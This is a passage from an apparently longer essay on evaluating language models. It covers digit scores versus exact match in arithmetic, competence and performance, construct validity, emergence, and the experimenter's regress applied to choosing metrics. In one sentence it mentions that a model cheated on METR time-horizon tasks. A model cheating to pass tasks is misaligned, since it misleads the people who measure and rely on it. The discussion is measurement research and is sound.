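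The next larger model's performance depends on why the digit was wrong. If the current model gets each digit right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it already gets 33 percent of five-digit answers completely right. A larger model that gets each digit right 95 percent of the time would get 77 percent. But if the current model has never learned to carry, a larger one will also fail on sums like this one unless it has learned to.

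*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case close to this one. A small transformer was trained to multiply four-digit numbers, writing each product with eight digits. It got about 81 percent of the digits right. If its errors had been independent, about 19 percent of the products would have been completely right, but only about 1 percent were. A network with 12 layers instead of 2 did no better, getting 80 percent of the digits and 1 percent of the products right. Both networks learned the digits at the two ends of the product but never mastered the four in the middle, where carries from many columns accumulate.

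The small network was large enough for the task, because it got 99 percent of the products right when the researchers also trained it to predict the running total behind each digit. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found an even simpler remedy, which was to put a space between digits. This raised a six-layer network's exact match from 1 to 89 percent. The 1 percent comes from a single run and the 89 percent is the best of three runs, but the other two reached 80 and 78 percent.

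No one could have predicted from a digit score of 81 percent that a larger network would stall or that a change in training would succeed. Separate scores for each digit position were more informative because they showed where learning had stopped. Satariyan and colleagues likewise warn that a model with a middling exact match score has mastered some positions and has yet to learn a few others, rather than being "halfway done". These networks are small and were trained on a single task, so they show that an average of partial credit can mislead a forecaster, but not how often.

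Neither the digit score nor exact match shows whether a model can carry. If the correct answer is 56,827, a model that adds every column correctly but never carries could answer 56,727. A model that carries perfectly but gets the last digit wrong could answer 56,828 and receive the same two scores. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare results on sums with and without carries, because the model that never carries gets only the sums without carries right. On random sums with five-digit answers, that model would get about 61 percent of the digits and 9 percent of the whole answers right.

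A high score under strict marking can also mislead. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann's *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examines how models add three-digit numbers. A model writes the first digit of the answer before the others, so it has to anticipate any carry. The paper concludes that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the middle column adds to 9, so whether a carry reaches the hundreds depends on the units. A model that does not look that far may begin its answer with 3 instead of 4.

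Both models got the first digit right in about 95 to 98 percent of ordinary sums. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model looking one column ahead would get 97.4 percent, and they take the close match as support. But their calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally common. A total of 9 comes up in one column in ten, which lowers the figure to about 95 percent, and the models mostly did better than that. On specially chosen sums, the models' errors were concentrated where the middle column added up to 9, which is stronger evidence.

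Evidence about the method can also come from inside a network. Satariyan and colleagues took the internal state from which their network predicts a digit and copied it into another multiplication that needed a different carry. In up to 84 percent of cases for one middle digit, the network then answered as if the carry had changed. They acknowledge that the copied state may hold the column's total rather than the carry alone. That total still includes the carry. The network gets 11 percent of products wrong, and the wrong digits are almost always off by one. It seems able to carry, but not reliably enough to get every product right.

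### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system can do from what it does on a particular occasion, a distinction they trace to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material and still perform badly because of panic.

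Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models mainly in one direction, doubting good results but accepting bad ones as proof that an ability is missing. Yet a competent model may fail because the test demands some unrelated skill, or because the model has too little room to work, like a student who can solve a problem on paper but not in their head. A competent model also doesn't have to add the way people do. A table of memorised sums would not count as competence, because it is no help with new sums, but an unfamiliar general method would. Looking one column ahead falls in between, since it works on most new sums and fails on a predictable minority.

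Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether demanding formats hide more ability in small models than in large ones. They took the idea from research on children, who may fail a task because they do not understand the question. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, easier and harder versions of four tests. In the grammar test, for example, the harder version asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, and the easier version checked which one the model assigned a higher probability.

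| Test | Harder version | Easier version | Did the harder version hold small models back more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting the grammatical sentence | Answer a question about the two sentences | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Measure the word's probability directly | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Choose from given answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
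| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose from given answers | No significant difference |

The easier versions also revealed abilities earlier in the training of one model, OLMo 7B, on the two tests the researchers tried. The Pythia models were an exception to the general pattern because the gap between the two versions hardly changed with model size.

Part of the gap on the digit patterns may come from guessing. A model that chooses from given answers gets some right by luck, while one that writes its own answer rarely does. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50 percent in both versions, but its result is statistically the weakest of the three. The choice of scale also matters, as Loftus warned about such comparisons. Hu and Frank measured most of the gaps in log odds, which treat a drop from 90 to 80 percent as equal to one from 60 to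 40.

Still, their results give good reason not to treat failure on a strict test as proof that a model lacks an ability. An ability may seem to emerge at a certain size partly because smaller models can't handle the test's format. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar case. A model cannot answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format, but it shows the ability in the probabilities it gives to different continuations.

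This does not necessarily favour partial credit. Hu and Frank marked each answer right or wrong in both versions of the grammar test, and they uncovered hidden ability by changing what the model had to do. Hu and Levy (2023) come closer to defending graded measures in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance in its answers to prompts. But those probabilities also need interpreting, since a model may assign a higher probability to a correct sum merely because it has learned how many digits to write.

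### Construct validity and the use of exact match

Whether a strict score is appropriate depends on the claim it has to support, which is the problem of construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of current practice, 29 experts examined 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

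| Practice | Share of benchmark articles |
|---|---|
| Used exact match for at least some scores | 81.3% |
| Used only exact match | 40.7% |
| Gave partial credit for at least some answers | 20.9% |
| Used only partial-credit scores | 0.9% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Wei's argument cannot justify most of this exact matching. The argument applies to tasks where someone needs the answer, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers who give a model exam questions usually want to measure its knowledge or reasoning, and a model can reason well but still get the final answer wrong because of a slip.

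GSM8K, a set of math word problems, is meant to test reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest that a model could give its answer as a mathematical expression, which the scoring software would evaluate. A model that correctly works out that it must multiply 17 by 24 would pass even if it cannot do the multiplication. The test would measure reasoning better and could still score every answer as right or wrong.

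The review's percentages depend partly on judgement. When two people reviewed the same articles, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside these conferences.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes two standard checks. Tests of the same ability should produce similar results, which psychologists call convergent validity, and should agree less with tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If digit scores and exact match both measure addition, models that do better on one should generally do better on the other. A disagreement would suggest that at least one measures something else, but would not show which.

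### Emergence without a sudden rise

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell take a stricter standard for emergence from complexity science, which studies how systems with many interacting parts acquire new properties. A physicist can describe the flow of a liquid with a few quantities, such as its pressure, without following each molecule. They ask for a similarly simple description of what happens inside a model, regardless of the shape of the curve.

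They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts produces a new internal organisation.
- Criticality: a rapid change brings such an organisation about.
- Compression: the system builds condensed internal representations and uses them.
- Novel bases: it finds new basic elements with which to encode regularities.
- Generalization: it can apply what it gained from one task to different tasks.

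A jump in scores is not enough by itself to show emergence. A computer program, for example, may start to work only when a programmer adds the last control loop, and some researchers would not call that improvement emergent. They are especially cautious about systems that learn from large amounts of human text, because training may have built in the ability piece by piece.

The multiplication network shows how demanding this standard is. It seems to compress what it needs from many columns into one quantity, the carry, and to use that to choose a digit. But Satariyan and colleagues trained the network on a million multiplications, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* argues that an ability that extensive training has "programmed" hardly deserves to be called emergent.

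This standard suits questions about a model's internal mechanism, but it does little to address the safety worries of 2022. If a model could suddenly carry out a cyberattack because it had learned the last missing step, the attack would be just as dangerous whether or not the ability counted as emergent. The standard also requires a system to meet "at least some" of five conditions but doesn't specify how many.

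### Breaking a task into parts

*Emergent abilities and grokking* suggests that the Stanford group and Wei are both partly right. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under a different metric, but he points out that people may not know how to divide a task into predictable parts, especially before they have solved it. So even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not show which new tasks the model could do.

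On this view, gradual improvement may underlie a jump, as the Stanford group argue, and the jump may still surprise everyone, as Wei argues. Whether it does depends largely on whether someone can identify the parts of the task in advance. OSWorld 2.0 did this for office work by dividing it into checkpoints. The steps needed for an undiscovered mathematical proof may become clear only after it is found. Barak supports his view with analogies and simple probability, and does not estimate how many tasks fall into each group.

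Knowing the parts of a task is also not enough if the score weights them badly. The steps of multiplication are well known, but Bai and colleagues' digit score gave the easy digits at the ends as much weight as the hard ones in the middle. The table lists the questions each measure can help answer and the main way that measure can go wrong.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
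| Can people rely on the model for this task? | Complete success on tasks from the intended use, with a required success rate | Test tasks are tidier than real ones |
| Can the model do the task at all? | Complete success over many attempts, in a format the model can handle | Lucky guesses |
| Is a failing model improving? | Partial credit, reported separately for each step or digit position | Progress on easy parts hides failure on hard ones |
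| Will a larger model succeed? | A score that has already predicted success in larger models of the same kind | The link breaks outside the tested range |
| Does the model use a particular method, such as carrying? | Problems on which shortcuts fail, and changes to the model's internal state | The model uses a shortcut no one has thought of |

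## The experimenter's regress and the choice of measure

Researchers who choose a measure to suit their question still need a way to tell whether it works. They would have to compare its results with what models can really do, which they know only from other measures. The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar circle in the dispute over whether anyone had detected gravitational waves.

### Weber's detectors

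General relativity predicts gravitational waves, which are so weak that they are very hard to detect. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built a detector from a large aluminium bar that a passing wave would set vibrating. Crystals turned the vibrations into an electrical signal. Noise also caused peaks in the signal, so he looked for peaks that occurred at the same time in two bars at different places. He also compared the two records with a time delay, to check that the matches were not due to chance. In 1969 he claimed to have found about seven peaks a day.

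Other physicists were sceptical, because a universe that produced so much radiation would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments found no waves. But Feiten recounts in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber criticised all six, and that some of Weber's critics found fault with five of them.

In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) used the case to describe what he called the experimenter's regress. A good detector registers gravitational waves if they reach the Earth in detectable strength, and nothing otherwise. But physicists had built the detectors to find out whether the waves were there. They needed a good detector to learn the right result, but they had to know the right result to tell which detectors were good.

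Repeating the experiment does not solve this. Collins (1975) had already argued in *The Seven Sexes* that experimenting is a skill, and that the only direct sign that someone has used it properly is that they get the right result. If other scientists fail to reproduce a finding, the scientist who reported it can therefore reply that the others did the experiment badly.

The circle causes no trouble when people agree on what counts as success. Collins also studied a physicist who struggled to build copies of a powerful type of laser, despite his experience and good contacts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Collins admitted that the circle was easy to break in this case. A working laser could vaporise concrete, so everyone could see whether a copy worked, whereas there was no such test for Weber's bar.

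Collins interviewed scientists about how they judged the competing experiments. Besides technical points, they mentioned the experimenter's personality, nationality and the prestige of the university. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could decide between the experiments. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, since scientists may use non-scientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

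The dispute ended around 1975, though never for Weber and his supporters. In *Son of Seven Sexes*, Collins (1981) argues that the negative results were ambiguous, because a physicist who detected nothing might have lacked skill. In his account, the physicist Richard Garwin was the first to publish an unambiguous rejection, and others followed. A member of one critical group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no waves would have "just sunk without trace".

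### The circle in the papers' own words

A good metric shows a jump when, and only when, the ability itself jumps. But researchers need a metric to find out whether the ability jumped. If exact match shows a jump and edit distance doesn't, whether they think exact match created the jump or edit distance hid it will depend on which metric they already trust.

The Stanford group wrote in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that real emergence should appear under "all reasonable metrics". They did not define "reasonable", but they wrote elsewhere in the paper that some metrics "distort" a model family's performance or "deform" its error rate per token. This wording suggests that they took the error rate per token as the true record of the ability. If that is the standard, a metric that deforms the error rate is misleading by definition, and an ability improves smoothly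 whenever the error rate does.

One could apply the same test to smooth improvement. If GPT-3's steady progress at addition were real, it should also appear under all reasonable metrics, but it doesn't appear under exact match. The test would then show that the ability neither jumped nor improved steadily. One can use the test to choose between the two only after ruling out one of the metrics as unreasonable.

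Wei prefers metrics that best measure "the behavior we care about", which makes the choice of metric depend openly on people's interests. But his objection to giving partial credit for near misses is also a claim about what a model can do, and that claim holds only if being able to add means producing correct sums. People's interests also vary, and a researcher watching for dangerous abilities may care a great deal about near misses.

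The Zhipu team, who plotted scores against pre-training loss, counted a falling Brier score as progress only once it was better than that of a model that gives every option the same probability. They assumed that being good at an exam means knowing something about the particular questions, not just being less overconfident. That is reasonable for an exam, but not for weather forecasts, where admitting uncertainty is useful in itself.

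### Shared answers and shared recordings

Nobody disputes what GPT-3 wrote, and anyone who has the stored answers can calculate exact match and edit distance and get the same numbers. *Replication after Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument by Collins and like-minded sociologists that exact replication was impossible and that much of an experimenter's knowledge is hard to put into words. Neither point applies to re-scoring, because a programmer can write down the whole rule for edit distance and anyone can run it.

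This contrast has limits, because the Stanford group could re-score answers from only GPT-3 and LaMDA. The group warned that science can suffer when developers do not release their models and outputs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Weber's critics also exchanged recordings and analysis programs with one another. They used a linear procedure to pick signals out of the noise, while Weber preferred a nonlinear one. They still found no waves when they tried Weber's procedure on their own recordings, so the choice of procedure could not explain their negative result.

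Switching the metric changed the result for GPT-3. The choice of metric therefore explains why the two camps saw differently shaped curves, but it does not establish which shape correctly describes the ability.

The experimenter's skill matters again when researchers ask whether a model can do a task at all. If a prompt gets no correct answers, either the model lacks the ability or the prompt is poor, and the obvious sign of a good prompt is that it gets correct answers. The software around the model raises the same problem. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got two very different scores on the same game-like environments when it was run with different software.

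This is very close to Collins's circle but easier to escape, because once someone finds a prompt that works, others can copy it word for word. Collins found that the knowledge needed to build the laser spread only through personal contact with people who had already built one.

### A circle or a disagreement about words

*The Experimenters' Regress* (Zuppone, 2018) separates two problems that Collins treated as one. In an infinite regress, one experiment checks a result, another checks whether the first check was done well, and so on without end. In a circle, researchers judge the instrument by the result and the result by the instrument. The dispute over metrics could involve only the circle, because nobody needs a further experiment to confirm that a computer has calculated edit distance correctly.

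One can argue that the two camps in the emergence dispute merely use "ability" in different senses. If they stopped using the word, they would still agree on how many sums each version of GPT-3 got right and how many tokens it got wrong. They would also agree that an accountant can't use a sum with a wrong digit. It is hard to think of anything about the answers they would still dispute. Weber and his critics could not have settled their argument this way, because they would still have disagreed about whether gravitational waves were shaking the bar.

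People usually use "ability" to mean something in a model that explains its test scores and will affect how it does on new problems. Carrying digits is an ability in this sense, and a metric can give the wrong impression of whether a model has it. Researchers therefore choose a metric partly based on what they already believe about the model.

Collins noticed that physicists who judged the detectors were also deciding what gravitational waves were like. If the critics' detectors worked but were tuned to different frequencies from Weber's, for example, the waves had to be confined to Weber's range. Similarly, a researcher who accepts exact match as the measure of addition treats adding as a single skill, while one who accepts digit scores treats it as a collection of parts.

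METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol involve both kinds of disagreement. How to count cheating depends on what the measurement is for, but whether the model could have solved the same tasks without cheating is a factual question.

The argument over the shape of GPT-3's curves was therefore largely about words. But a real circle arises when people ask what a model that scores zero might be able to do, or what its successor will do. Zuppone argues that such a circle justifies scepticism only if researchers have no other way to find the correct result. Philosophers and historians have proposed several.

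### Calibration with known signals

The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied to Collins in 1994 with *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a title he reused for a 1999 chapter. He argued that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. One was calibration, which means testing an instrument on something already known. A new spectrometer, for example, should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but Weber's apparatus failed this test.

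Collins replied that calibration works only if the test signal resembles the real one. An electrical pulse at one end of a bar may not affect it as a gravitational wave would, since a wave acts on the whole bar. One researcher raised this objection at the time and tried to calibrate his detector with a small rotating bar instead. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his results longer if he had refused to accept calibration by electrical pulses. According to Nautilus, Weber did suggest that his detectors might be more sensitive than the usual calculations implied, because those calculations rested on untested assumptions.

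Collins argues that the physicists broke the circle by agreeing to accept the pulse as a substitute for a wave. He denies having called Weber's critics irrational. Franklin answers that the gravitational-wave case is unusual, and that in most experiments the test signal is clearly suitable. Where this isn't clear, physicists work hard to find out.

Researchers could calibrate a metric with artificial models built to have known abilities. Suppose they want to use the share of correct digits as an early sign that a model will soon get whole sums right. The table, which excludes lucky guesses, shows three kinds of artificial model that write five-digit answers.

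| Digits right | Exact match if digit errors are independent | Exact match if each answer is all right or all wrong | Exact match if models master one digit position at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model with a digit score of 80 percent could get most sums right, a third of them, or none. Researchers will therefore learn different things from the calibration depending on which kind of artificial model they choose, as Collins's objection would predict. The Stanford group's calculation assumes that errors are independent, as in the first kind. The small multiplication network that never mastered the middle digits was closer to the last kind.

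But researchers can check which kind a real model resembles by looking at where it makes errors. If the errors are all in the same digit position, the assumption of independent errors is wrong. Franklin's answer therefore works better here than it did for gravitational waves, where no one could compare the electrical pulses with a real wave.

Another useful test is to apply a measure where everyone agrees there is nothing to find. Weber once reported coincidences between two detectors when the data had been taken four hours apart, so a passing wave could not have caused them. A model that ignores the questions can provide the same kind of test for the Brier score, by showing that the score can fall without any learning. Both camps can accept this kind of test without agreeing on what ability is. It can expose false alarms, but it cannot decide between two measures that both pass.

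Physicists can also rely on theory. Slobodan Perović discusses an example in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (2017). To measure the mass of the top quark, physicists need to identify the traces of another particle, the bottom quark. Better identification improves the measurement, and vice versa. Perović argues that this does not trap them in Collins's circle. As Zuppone explains, he thinks they avoid it because they agree on the background theories. Research on language models has no comparable theory, since scaling laws describe only the average loss.

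### Independent checks

Franklin's other main answer to Collins is that different methods can independently confirm a result. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who noted that the same pattern of dots in cells appears under several kinds of microscope. The microscopes work on different physical principles, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

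Applying several metrics to the same answers does not provide this kind of support. Any peculiarities of the answers can affect every metric, and the metrics may also work in similar ways. On addition problems, for instance, the partial-credit measures ROUGE and BLEU behave much like exact match, so a jump under all three is hardly better evidence than a jump under one.

Experiments that use different models or methods are more independent of each other. The Zhipu team and Snell and colleagues, for example, both found a turning point on MMLU that remained under a graded measure. Their agreement makes it less likely that either result came from a flaw in the experiment.

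Collins accepts that such agreement can confirm a result. But he argues that a different kind of experiment cannot refute a result, because the result's defenders can blame the difference in design. Zuppone objects that a test may fail to support one result and still support its rival.

Her objection works only if the two results contradict each other. In grokking, for example, accuracy on new examples can rise suddenly while a measure of the internal mechanism improves gradually. Both results can be true unless "the ability" has to be either the accuracy or the mechanism, and the experiments cannot settle that.

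### An old sceptical argument

Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, argue that Collins rediscovered an ancient argument. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus pointed out that people who want to establish a standard of truth need an earlier standard to judge it by, and then another to judge that one. Collins acknowledged these forerunners but replied that they predated controlled experiments.

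If Godin and Gingras are right, the experimenter's regress gives no special reason to distrust tests of language models, because the same argument applies to thermometers and eyesight, which people rely on every day. Godin and Gingras recommend the answer of the "mitigated" sceptics, who accepted that certainty is out of reach but thought people could still tell better-supported claims from worse ones.

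On this view, a developer does not have to prove that a digit score measures the true ability to add before acting on it. If such a score rises on a dangerous task, the developer can weigh the cost of extra testing against the risk of missing a dangerous ability. The circle remains, but it matters less in practice. People still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a company eager to release a model may accept less evidence of safety than the people the model could harm would.

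The comparison with eyesight also makes the problem look easier than it is. People spend their lives checking what they see against what they touch and the results of their actions. A benchmark may be only a few months old, and researchers may have little experience of how its scores relate to work outside the test.

### How thermometers improved without a standard

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists escaped a similar circle. They wanted to know whether the liquid in a thermometer expands evenly as the temperature rises, but to check this they seemed to need another thermometer they already knew to be accurate.

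People first judged thermometers by their own sense of hot and cold. If the liquid in a tube rose when things felt clearly hotter, they had some reason to trust it, and they could then use it to correct their sensations. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but the liquid stands at the same height either way.

In the 1840s, the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault compared different types of thermometer without assuming that any of them was right. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he preferred them. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to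 develop a better one, and use the better one to correct the original.

Researchers who test language models could also start with clear cases. A model that gets every sum right is better at adding than one that writes random digits. Any sensible measure should rank it higher, and both exact match and digit scores do.

Regnault's stricter requirement is that results stay the same when researchers change something that should not matter. Token edit distance can fail this test because models divide numbers into tokens in different ways. If the right answer is 56827, a model that writes 56111 is three tokens off when each digit is a token, but one token off when the last three digits form a single token. METR's time horizon failed a similar check in Gregory Lewis's experiment, where better results on short tasks shortened the horizon.

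Before numerical scales, temperature instruments could show only which of two things was hotter. Some findings about language models likewise depend only on the order of scores. Wei's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Small models do worse with it than when they answer directly, while large models do much better. Stretching the score axis cannot remove this reversal, though scoring the answers differently might. The reversal is therefore a safer basis than a steep curve for a claim about qualitative change.

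The process Chang describes may not work for abilities. Thermometers improved over generations, and physicists eventually developed a theory of temperature that supported the measurements. Developers replace language models within months, and "the ability to add" may turn out to be several abilities that don't fit on one scale. Consistency alone is also not enough, since a metric that gave every model 50 points would be consistent.

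### Deciding what the measurement is for

Some of the difficulty disappears if researchers first decide why they are measuring. It is easier to judge whether exact match is a good way for a bookkeeper to choose a model than whether it is a good measure of addition in general, because the bookkeeper can see whether the accounts balance. People can then recognise success without relying on the metric, as they could with the laser by its effect on concrete.

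This works only when people can observe success and can safely wait for it. If a measure is meant to warn that a model could help someone make a weapon, nobody wants to check the measure by waiting for the weapon. Developers have to use a substitute, such as a harmless task that seems to require similar skills. They then face Collins's objection to calibration again, because they need to know that the substitute resembles the real task.

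The timing of the choice also matters. The Stanford group warned that a researcher can choose a metric to create an emergent ability or to make one disappear. Zuppone describes a proposal by the philosopher David Teira that could help, in which the parties to a medical controversy agree on safeguards against bias for their trials. The result may still be biased, but not in favour of any one party.

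The two camps in the emergence dispute could likewise agree, before the next family of models is ready, on the tasks, the number of test items, the metrics and how steep a rise would count as a jump. Neither camp could then pick a metric because it gave the curve they wanted. But they might agree on a poor metric, and Collins could fairly say that an agreement between people had ended the argument.

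### Successful prediction

Both camps already value prediction. The Stanford group described the changes under graded measures as "predictable", and Wei welcomed the idea of a surrogate metric. The two sides can judge a forecast without agreeing on which score measures the real ability, because both can calculate whether the forecast was right.

Prediction is therefore the most promising way to settle the dispute over unpredictability. Wei claims that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models trained with half the compute. A series of correct forecasts of those behaviours would refute the claim, even if people still disagreed about partial credit.

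A surrogate metric can successfully predict an ability without measuring it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading scores because both increase with age. Similarly, a digit score could rise along with exact match in one family of models because both improve with training. If developers changed the training method, the digit score might stop predicting exact match. The forecaster also has to choose which score to predict, and predicting a benchmark score accurately is not the same as predicting whether a model will be useful or dangerous.

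Failed forecasts are harder to interpret, and the researcher's skill matters as much here as it did in Weber's case. Collins says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that a scientist cannot know whether a replication refutes a finding without knowing that the work was done adequately. The same is true of forecasts, because a researcher who finds no scaling law may have tuned the small models badly, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues showed. If the only sign of good tuning were that a law appeared, researchers would face the experimenter's regress again.

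Another sign is that the small models' best loss stops improving as researchers try new settings. This does not depend on whether the results fit a curve, so it gives researchers a reason to trust a negative result. Checking for it takes more computation, and a better setting may still lie outside the range they searched.

Physicists eventually detected gravitational waves with a different kind of instrument. Collins (2016) wrote in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that people could from then on judge the competence of such experiments by their outcomes. Forecasting could reach a similar stage. No published method has a strong enough record yet, but if one correctly predicted many abilities across several families of models, researchers would have good reason to attribute an unexpected failure to something new in the model rather than to the method.
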